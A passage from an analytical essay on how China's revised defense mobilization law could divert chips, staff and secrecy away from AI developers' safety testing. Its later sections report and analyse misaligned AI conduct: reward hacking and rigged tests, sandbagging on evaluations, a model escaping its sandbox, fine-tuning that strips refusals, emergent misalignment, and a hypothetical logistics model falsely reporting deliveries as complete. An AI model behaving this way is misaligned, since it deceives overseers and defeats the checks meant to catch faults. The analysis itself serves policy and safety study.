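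Priority means a customer is served first, but it does not oblige a supplier to give that customer ownership of a model or to remove the model's refusals. A contractor might ask for a model that answers questions the public version refuses, and the dispute would then be about whether the contract or the military task required it. Article 49 offers compensation for direct economic losses to companies that take on military tasks. Its wording does not clearly cover suppliers further down the chain, such as a cloud company that could not serve a bank because it had to serve a priority customer first.

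Article 45 complicates this slightly by defining military goods as equipment, supplies, special production machinery, instruments "and so on" for military use. The drafters had physical goods in mind, but an AI system built into a drone would probably count as part of the equipment. Article 47 also shows that the drafters understood military work depends on software.

### Engineers and national defense service

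The revision also widens the pool of people the armed forces can call up. The 2010 chapter dealt with "reserve personnel", a term that later legislation narrowed. The new chapter uses "reserve manpower", which includes militia members and people registered for military service. Xu told Tong that the new term brings technical specialists and people working in science and industry into the pool if they are in the militia or on the register.

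Articles 32 and 33 require this reserve to be updated continually and to match people's skills to the work. Li described a shift from organizing the reserve by people's status to organizing it by their ability. The new law also drops the special reserve areas for technical personnel and relies on industries to keep these personnel in reserve instead. An AI engineer's employer and occupation could therefore matter more than their home district.

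After activation, a military unit can send the call-up notice itself. Previously, the county conscription office sent it. Under Article 37, people marked for call-up may not leave their registered area without permission, and those who have already left must return or wait where they are. Article 38 allows some deferments on grounds taken from the law on reservists, but it has no special provision for people who run a company's safety tests.

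National defense service is separate from joining the armed forces and covers many more people. A cybersecurity engineer, for instance, might defend a telecom network under army command without becoming a soldier. The April draft kept the 2010 rules on age, specialists and pay.

The draft's Article 58 added cybersecurity to the kinds of organization that owe service. These organizations must set up and train support teams in peacetime. The list does not name AI developers, but it ends with an open-ended "and other" organizations. An official could argue that a developer whose models find software flaws is partly a cybersecurity company, and the argument gets stronger as the models get better at finding them. Moonshot could reply that its main business is selling access to a general-purpose model. No public interpretation settles whether such a developer counts as a cybersecurity organization.

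### Taking property

The April draft kept the 2010 definition of civilian resources, which covers data centres and chips, whether owned or rented. It is unclear whether the definition also covers model weights. The draft added "data" and "software" to the articles on military suppliers but not to this definition, so the best argument for excluding weights is that the drafters named software where they meant to include it. The opposing argument is that weights are a resource the army can use, and that the National Defense Law allows the state to take "other properties". Officials would probably accept the second argument in a war, although it requires a looser reading of the text.

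The late addition of expropriation makes the question more important, because the state could become the owner of an unreleased model and tell the developer to stop using it. The developer would lose much more than if an agency only took a copy. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* describes the addition as increasing the state's power to seize private property. That is true of this law, although the National Defense Law had allowed expropriation since 2009.

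Officials have begun explaining the property rules to businesses. On 27 November 2026 the mobilization office of Nanjing's Gulou district held a lecture for an audience that included company managers and militia commanders. The Yangtse Evening Post reported that the state may expropriate or requisition vehicles, sites and equipment if its reserves fall short. The revised law keeps the exemptions for homes and care institutions and the rules on giving receipts and returning property. Officials must pay "fair and reasonable" compensation.

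These protections closely follow the draft. "Fair and reasonable" improves on the 2010 wording, which promised compensation only under state regulations, but the draft also kept the reference to regulations. The Nanjing report does not explain how an official would price an AI model, whose value lies mostly in future sales.

The draft also repeated a rule that lets the armed forces requisition civilian property for exercises or training before mobilization is declared. Article 66 leaves such requisitions to separate regulations issued by the State Council and the Central Military Commission. An army unit could in principle borrow servers for an exercise under this rule, and the mobilization law itself does not limit how long the unit could keep them.

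### Special measures, lawsuits and penalties

The draft kept the special measures of the 2010 law and added radio to the industries that the authorities could put under control after activation. Only the State Council and the Central Military Commission can decide to use special measures, but a provincial government carries them out if they cover only part of the province. The second version of the draft added that the measures must be necessary and reasonable and that officials must adjust them as circumstances change. This gives an AI company a better argument than it had under the 2010 law. If an order shut down all of its computers when the army needed half of them, the company could call the order unreasonable, but it would have to persuade the officials who issued it or their superiors.

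Information controls are more specific than before. The draft's Article 70 requires the authorities to manage "all types of communication platform" after activation and deal with illegal content. The final law also bans making up or spreading false mobilization information. This ban was written with human rumour-mongers in mind and does not specify how much care a developer must take, so it would be hard to apply to a chatbot that invented a call-up notice. Most developers would probably have their models refuse questions about mobilization, and testing those refusals would take some of the time they might have spent testing for dangerous abilities.

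A company that wanted to challenge an order might have to wait. Article 75 of the draft keeps the 2010 rule on suspending cases and extends it to claims for state compensation, so a developer's claim for damaged servers could also be delayed. Suspension is not automatic, and it depends on a mobilization order. The clause would not seem to apply if the State Council and the Central Military Commission used the emergency route and the president never issued such an order.

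Under the draft, as under the 2010 law, the authorities set a deadline for compliance, then compel it and may impose a fine. The draft adds withholding survey data to the list of offences. It still sets no maximum fine, so managers cannot work out how much a refusal would cost, although forced compliance would worry them more than the fine if the army wanted their chips.

Officials still face discipline for mishandling requisitioned property, but also for refusing a mobilization order or delaying a plan. In a crisis, a local official would probably worry more that a superior will complain about delay than that a developer will complain about a missing receipt.

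### Competing readings of the law

Hoffman reads the technology provisions as a way to make civilian infrastructure a "foundational layer" for military operations. The new wording on data and software supports this reading, and the late additions strengthen it. Hoffman also concludes that the state can mobilize a model such as Kimi K3. This is true in a loose sense, since the state can call up the people who build the model, take the computers that run it and demand priority for military suppliers that use it. The law's text gives less support to the idea that the state can requisition the model itself.

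The Institute for the Study of War concentrates on civilian ships, which are much easier to justify requisitioning under the property rules than a language model. A ferry clearly fits the definition of civilian resources, the army knows what it would use one for, and officials can return it afterwards. This legal difference doesn't show that the state cares less about AI.

Requisition under the law depends on activation and a shortage of reserves, and it comes with exemptions, receipts and compensation. The Taiwanese analyst Yang Tai-yuan therefore overstates the text when he calls the law "a blank check". His description is more accurate as a prediction of how the law will be used, because the officials who want the property also judge whether most of these conditions are met.

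Xu says the revision balances the state's ability to assemble resources quickly with strict procedures that limit its power and protect owners. Some changes, including the secrecy rule and the test of reasonableness, do protect owners. But Xu works for the army's university, and the interview in the military press did not cover what a company could do if officials ignored those limits.

The Chinese government answers foreign criticism by saying that the law is defensive and resembles the US Defense Production Act, which lets the US government have its orders filled first. Because the grounds for mobilization include threats to national unity, calling the law defensive does little to clarify when it could be used.

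Article 49 resembles the US Defense Production Act, which also gives military orders priority. The American law is broader in one respect, since the Pentagon routinely uses it to prioritize orders in peacetime, while Article 49 applies only after activation. The US government has also used the act to require AI companies to report on their most powerful models, including safety test results. That requirement came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. China's survey duty could also be used to collect facts about a developer, but its stated purpose is to find resources for mobilization.

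Much of the rest of the Chinese law has no equivalent in the Defense Production Act, which does not let the government call up engineers, control the media or restrict where people can go, and no longer lets it requisition property. Other American laws grant some of these powers, so a fair comparison would need to include them. American companies can also challenge an order in courts that the president does not control. A Chinese developer that thought an order exceeded Article 49 could complain to the authorities, but it would still have to supply the computing power while it waited for an answer.

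## What activation would do to an AI developer and its safety checks

China has never publicly activated its mobilization law, so this section uses a hypothetical AI developer to show what could happen. A private company in Hangzhou owns 10,000 AI chips, runs a popular chatbot and has no military contracts. It has just finished training a new model but has not yet tested it for dangerous abilities. On a Monday morning, the Chinese navy starts turning ships away from Taiwan's ports.

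### The first week of an invented blockade

On Monday the State Council and the Central Military Commission declare a direct threat to national unity. They use the emergency route in Article 14, which lets them act at once while reporting to the Standing Committee. They do not have to call the blockade a war. Domino Theory quotes an Institute for the Study of War briefing that suggests Beijing could invoke the revised law "below the threshold of war", though the 2010 law did not require a war either.

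Officials may have to wait for the Standing Committee's decision before exercising some of the powers used later in the week. In this case they go ahead anyway, and the Standing Committee could settle the matter by voting for mobilization a day or two later.

An American cut-off of overseas data centres could by then give Beijing a second ground for mobilizing. The revised law protects China's "development interests", and Zhang Cong of the army's National Defense University described AI as an important carrier of those interests in PLA Daily in November 2026. Zhang also lists computing power, data and unmanned systems among the new resources for mobilization.

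On Tuesday the national mobilization commission decides which agencies get what. Under Article 17 its member agencies carry out its decisions, and under Article 15 local governments organize the tasks passed down to them. The Hangzhou company would therefore probably hear from its city or provincial government rather than the military. The articles on the commission do not require anyone to check what the chips are being used for at the time.

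The requisition order arrives on Wednesday and covers 8,000 chips. This is the easiest step to justify because chips are equipment. In *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*, Kwiatkowski cites Article 64 of the final law, which obliges every organization and individual to accept requisition and expropriation. The April draft did not exempt machines used for safety tests or require officials to leave a company any minimum number of machines.

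The army might prefer to leave the servers in place and run its own work on them remotely. The draft does not mention taking over computing time. Zhang Cong writes that the provision on development interests still needs detailed supporting rules before officials can apply it, and they would surely need such rules for computing power too.

Taking over the company would go further than taking most of its chips. Kwiatkowski notes that in 2023, more than a year into its invasion of Ukraine, Russia put the local subsidiaries of Danone and Carlsberg under "temporary management". China's requisition rules cover property and do not describe officials running a business. To replace the Hangzhou company's managers, the state would have to expropriate the business or stretch its power to put certain industries under "control".

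A ministry could use the second paragraph of Article 49 to send forty engineers from an AI developer to a defense contractor without making them soldiers. In the People's Daily text of the law, that paragraph has State Council departments organize "relevant" organizations to supply technology and staff to those with military tasks. Under the April draft, an official who refused or delayed arranging such support would face discipline. The article does not limit how many people a ministry can ask for or how long they must stay, and it does not exempt the people who run the company's safety tests.

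The authorities could also call on the engineers, as citizens, for national defense service. Under the draft, people on that service must obey commands and keep secrets, and their employer must support them. The company itself would probably not owe service, because the final law's list of sectors still omits AI development, according to *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), a brief by Datenna, which sells intelligence on Chinese firms.

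Friday's demand is for a military version of the new model that answers questions the public version will refuse. No article in the law covers such a demand. Officials would probably start with a contract. If the company accepted one, Article 49 would require it to deliver on time and to the right quality. The draft also lets a government penalize a company for refusing or deliberately delaying military procurement, so a company that held the model back for a month of tests would need to show the delay was not deliberate.

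If the company refused the contract, officials might use the draft law's property chapter. Under Article 64, whoever alters requisitioned property for the army must follow the military user's plan and finish on schedule. Retraining a model to drop its refusals is also an alteration, though the drafters were presumably thinking of ships and vehicles. Article 64 would apply only if a model's weights count as a civilian resource, which the law leaves unsettled. Kwiatkowski noticed that the revision dropped a sentence from the 2010 law under which the state paid for such conversions.

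By the weekend the company has a second model it can't talk about. Article 11, on secrecy, makes no exception for warning users, outside testers or other developers about a dangerous fault. But it forbids only "illegal" disclosure, so a later regulation could let engineers report faults to an approved safety body, though the law itself does not set one up.

### The arithmetic of a delayed test

The requisition would slow the company's release testing even though no official told it to stop. The test normally takes 14 days on 2,000 chips. After the requisition, the company has 2,000 chips left, but its chatbot and paying customers need 1,500 of them. On the remaining 500 chips, the same test would take 56 days.

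The table shows how the delay grows as the state takes more chips, if existing services keep their 1,500.

| Chips requisitioned | Chips left for testing | Days needed for the full test |
|---|---|---|
| 6,500 | 2,000 | 14 |
| 7,000 | 1,500 | 19 |
| 7,500 | 1,000 | 28 |
| 8,000 | 500 | 56 |
| 8,400 | 100 | 280 |
| 8,500 | 0 | Never finishes |

The state can take almost two thirds of the chips without delaying the test, if the company uses the rest only for the test. Beyond that point, the delay grows very quickly. An official might see little difference between taking 7,500 chips and taking 8,400, but for the company it is the difference between four weeks and nine months.

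The calculation assumes that the test divides evenly across any number of chips. That is roughly true of question sets, which the company can run in batches, but a very large model needs a minimum number of chips to run. A model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters stored at four bits each, takes up 1.4 terabytes. The company would need at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold it in memory, well below the 500 in the calculation.

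Managers could take 56 days to run the full test, which the army is unlikely to accept. They could shut down the chatbot and cut off every paying customer, which would free exactly the 1,500 chips needed to finish in 14 days but end the company's income. If one of those customers made missiles, Article 49 would require the company to keep serving it. Or they could keep the 14-day schedule and run only a quarter of the test, since 500 chips supply 7,000 chip-days in that time.

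The company seems most likely to run a quarter of the test, and the law would influence which quarter. If the company still planned a public launch, it would have to pass the official content tests to register the model. Tests for help with weapons, hacking or escaping control are voluntary, so managers could drop them without breaking a rule. Even then, the published record would accurately show that the company had tested the model before release.

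An AI developer could run short of staff before it runs short of chips. If a mobilization order took half of the people who interpret its harder safety tests, returning the company's chips would not put the testing back on schedule.

Some testing would continue because the army needs it. Article 49 requires good quality, and the draft lets governments penalize companies whose military goods or services fall below the agreed standard. An officer buying a model to identify ships will want to know how often it mistakes a ferry for a destroyer. The officer has less reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test.

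### Four ways to lose a check

Diverting resources, as in the calculation, is one way to lose a safety check. An official can also waive a rule, secrecy can keep outsiders from reviewing a model, and developers can remove its refusals for military use. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

A waiver is the most visible, because someone with authority has to suspend or ignore a requirement. In the hypothetical case, hardly anyone needs one, because the registration rules do not cover a military version and the tests for dangerous abilities were voluntary. Waivers would matter more if China passed a law requiring those tests. A wartime official would then have to take personal responsibility for dropping them, and some would hesitate after the Dali mask affair of 2020, in which several officials lost their posts over an unlawful requisition.

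Diversion leaves no such decision to review or appeal. The official who took the chips can say the company chose to shorten its test, and the company can say it had no choice. The simplest protection would be a rule that requisition must leave enough computing power for testing. Under that rule, the army in this case would get 6,500 chips instead of 8,000, or 19 percent fewer. The existing rule that special measures must be reasonable would help little, because requisition comes under a separate chapter.

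Secrecy can do harm even when the company runs every test. Because Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights, Britain's AI Security Institute could test the model and report that it had got around its test environment. No foreign institute would get to examine the Hangzhou company's military model. Secrecy could also keep safety findings from being shared inside China. If army engineers found that the military version sometimes faked the results of its work, the public chatbot built from the same weights would probably have the same fault, but the engineers might not be free to tell the team that runs it. Reviewers with security clearance could help if they were allowed to talk to both sides.

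Removing refusals changes the model itself, and it takes very little computing power. Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, made it answer nearly any harmful request. A chip shortage would therefore prevent thorough testing long before it prevented anyone from removing the refusals.

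Armies have legitimate reasons to want this, since a model that refuses to discuss missiles is of little use to an air-defense unit. But retraining can have unintended effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave hostile answers about a fifth of the time, in some cases saying that AI should enslave humans. The experiment used deliberately bad code, so it does not predict what training on military documents would do, but it does mean that a developer can't assume an altered model behaves like the original outside the area that was altered. The altered model needs its own test, and in this case there are only 500 chips for both models.

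### Misaligned AI in a crisis

A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. It need not be hostile or conscious. Training rewards a model for results that people can measure, and the model may learn to score well without achieving what the developers wanted. For example, a model rewarded for passing software tests may learn to rig the tests. Developers can't yet confidently determine a model's goals from its weights, so they rely heavily on observing its behavior in many situations.

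Haste weakens that method because a shorter test covers fewer situations and is especially likely to miss rare faults. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 30,000 tasks has about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one example. If the test is cut to 7,500 tasks, the chance falls to 53 percent. Even when an example appears, someone has to notice it among thousands of ordinary results.

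Safety testing is harder when a model deliberately does worse once it recognizes a test, a problem that China's own safety framework mentions. Catching this usually involves varying the tests, comparing the results with the model's behavior in real use, and having several teams examine the model. A secret program has fewer teams to examine it and may have no record of ordinary public use for comparison.

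A more speculative concern is that a misaligned system could benefit from a crisis. In peacetime, a company might give a new model limited access and expand it over several months. In a war, the army could put the same model on thousands of machines, connect it to supply and communications networks, and let it act when nobody is available to approve each step. The military writers Liang Min and Yang Shengli already want mobilization software that keeps working when commanders are out of contact.

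Officers would also be slower to switch off a model. For example, a model that routes fuel and ammunition might have learned in training to keep its delivery figures high, and start reporting late deliveries as complete. A peacetime manager who suspected this could shut it down for a week and investigate. During a blockade, officers might judge that a week without the system would do more harm than the false reports, but they would be relying on figures the system itself supplied. The model could stay in use this way without having any plan to seize power.

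The early steps in this argument have decent evidence. Several models, including Kimi K3, have broken out of test environments, and developers do find models that cheat on tasks. The later steps have much less evidence. No known AI system has tried to start or prolong a military crisis for its own ends, and escaping a sandbox to improve a score does not show that a model can carry out a long plan against people who are looking for such plans.

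Military use could make some failures less likely. A model on an army network with no internet connection has fewer ways to reach outside systems than a public chatbot does, and soldiers are used to procedures that require two people to approve a dangerous act. These protections work best when the model does a narrow job, and less well if commanders connect it to everything because they are short of staff.

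Governments could agree in advance on how to handle such failures. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That covers the gravest decision but not other uses of AI, such as those involving fuel, ships and hacking tools. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke has proposed direct safety channels between American and Chinese companies, which would cover more. After activation, though, an engineer in China who used such a channel to report a fault in a military model could be breaking Article 11.

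### Scenarios in which China merges its developers

The best-known scenario of this kind is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In mid-2026, China's leader decides that the country has fallen behind and starts to nationalize AI research. Companies first have to share what they know, and over the next year the best researchers join a group led by DeepCent.

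In the scenario, the group moves to a guarded zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power station. It uses almost half of China's AI computing power, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to the site. Some party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to take away the West's advantage in chips. In the ending where neither country slows down, a misaligned American system uses the fear of losing to China to gain increasingly broad powers.

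The scenario assumes that China's leader comes to see AI as decisive for national power, that rival companies can merge without losing their best people, and that the state can gather scarce chips in one place. China had not merged its developers or gathered their chips by the date in the story. In late 2026 its leading developers were still separate companies competing for staff and investors, and their chips were spread across hundreds of data centres. The missed date suggests that Chinese leaders saw less need for a merger, or more drawbacks to one, than the story supposes. It does not refute the mechanism, because the scenario describes one plausible path rather than a fixed timetable.

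*AI 2027* also reverses the order of events in the Hangzhou case. In *AI 2027*, China centralizes its developers to win an AI race, and the shortage of chips then makes a blockade look attractive. In the Hangzhou case, the blockade comes first and the army takes chips for jobs it already has. A merged national laboratory might keep a large safety team because its leaders would expect to build something powerful. An army that wants computing power within days would not have that reason to keep one.

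*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the Oxford research group Forethought, tentatively concluded that a single Western project would be a bad idea, largely because it would concentrate power. A merger can help safety teams by easing the pressure on companies to release before their rivals. China would get that benefit only if a merged Chinese group did not feel the same pressure from the United States, and in a war over Taiwan it would.

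Rivals may act against a country that merges its AI developers. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state which seemed close to dominating others through AI would provoke sabotage, from cyberattacks up to strikes on data centres. Their argument depends on each side knowing roughly what the other is building, and requisition would make that harder. American analysts might learn that the Chinese army had taken chips from six developers without learning whether it was using them to plan convoys or to train one enormous model. The cautious assumption would be that it was training the model, but that would endanger everyone by making sabotage more likely.

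### How much would be lost?

If a blockade began tomorrow, it would probably make little difference to safety checks at Chinese developers, because they have so few. The Hangzhou company might lose a test that would not have stopped the release anyway.

Activation would do more harm to safety checks if the standards Beijing has promised make those checks more rigorous. A rigorous test needs more chips and skilled staff than a token one, so it is more likely to be dropped when they are scarce. Even a token test has some value, because the people who run it know the model well and are the first to be asked when it behaves strangely. If they are working for a defense contractor in another city, the company has to investigate without them.

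The party's attachment to control is a stronger reason for optimism. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that success in building artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities, would bring such models, including how developers align them, under party-state governance. Leaders who worry about chatbots mentioning politically sensitive anniversaries are unlikely to tolerate one that ignores orders. The mobilization powers could help them act. Under the draft's special measures, officials could take control of information networks, order a dangerous service shut down across a whole province, and requisition the chips it runs on. An American president who tried this would quickly face a lawsuit.

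These powers help only after someone in authority knows there is a problem. Developers have no clear duty to report what their internal tests find, and officials have reason to fear being blamed for delay. An engineer with an ambiguous test result would have to persuade a manager, who would have to persuade a local official, who would have to tell the army that its model was late. China would probably act quickly to stop a model that had visibly gone wrong, but slowly if there were only a chance that the model would do so.

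The leadership's recent attitude to AI is another reason not to overestimate its caution. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), the success of DeepSeek's R1 model gave China's leaders new confidence, and they encouraged local governments to speed up the use of AI across critical infrastructure while promising better AI laws. In a war, their desire to control AI would conflict with their desire to use it widely.

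Some people in China worry about the risks of mobilizing too hard. Hoffman quotes a Chinese article from March 2026 on whether the state could keep mobilizing people, money and technology in an intense war without setting off "economic and social risks". Officials who share that worry might leave a chatbot company enough chips to serve hospitals, banks and factories. But that would protect the company's services, which already have their 1,500 chips in the example, and the test would still have to compete for the remaining chips.

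Requisition might also reduce the danger by slowing the most advanced work. Suppose the Hangzhou company's next model would take 90 days to train on 6,000 chips. Training it on 500 chips would take 1,080 days, almost three years. The company couldn't release an untested new model until it had finished training one, and a short war might end before any Chinese developer released a new frontier model.

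Whether this happens depends on what the army does with the chips. If it spreads them across headquarters to run existing models, frontier training slows and the main risk comes from hasty use. If the state pools 8,000 chips from each of five companies, the resulting 40,000 could in theory do the same training in two weeks, though chips of different makes in different cities are hard to link for training. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei processors shows how long such problems can last. A crisis of a few weeks would therefore probably slow Chinese training. A long confrontation would give engineers time to build the pooled cluster, and the mobilization system's secrecy would already cover it.

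Mobilization would change almost nothing about what an army or a criminal can do with a model whose weights are already published, such as Kimi K3, because neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can recall the copies. In a crisis, though, the state would have good military reasons to stop developers from publishing the weights of later models. That would keep dangerous abilities away from some people who might misuse them, but it would also end the easiest way for foreigners to find out what a Chinese model can do. They would have to wait until an unpublished wartime model did something they could see.
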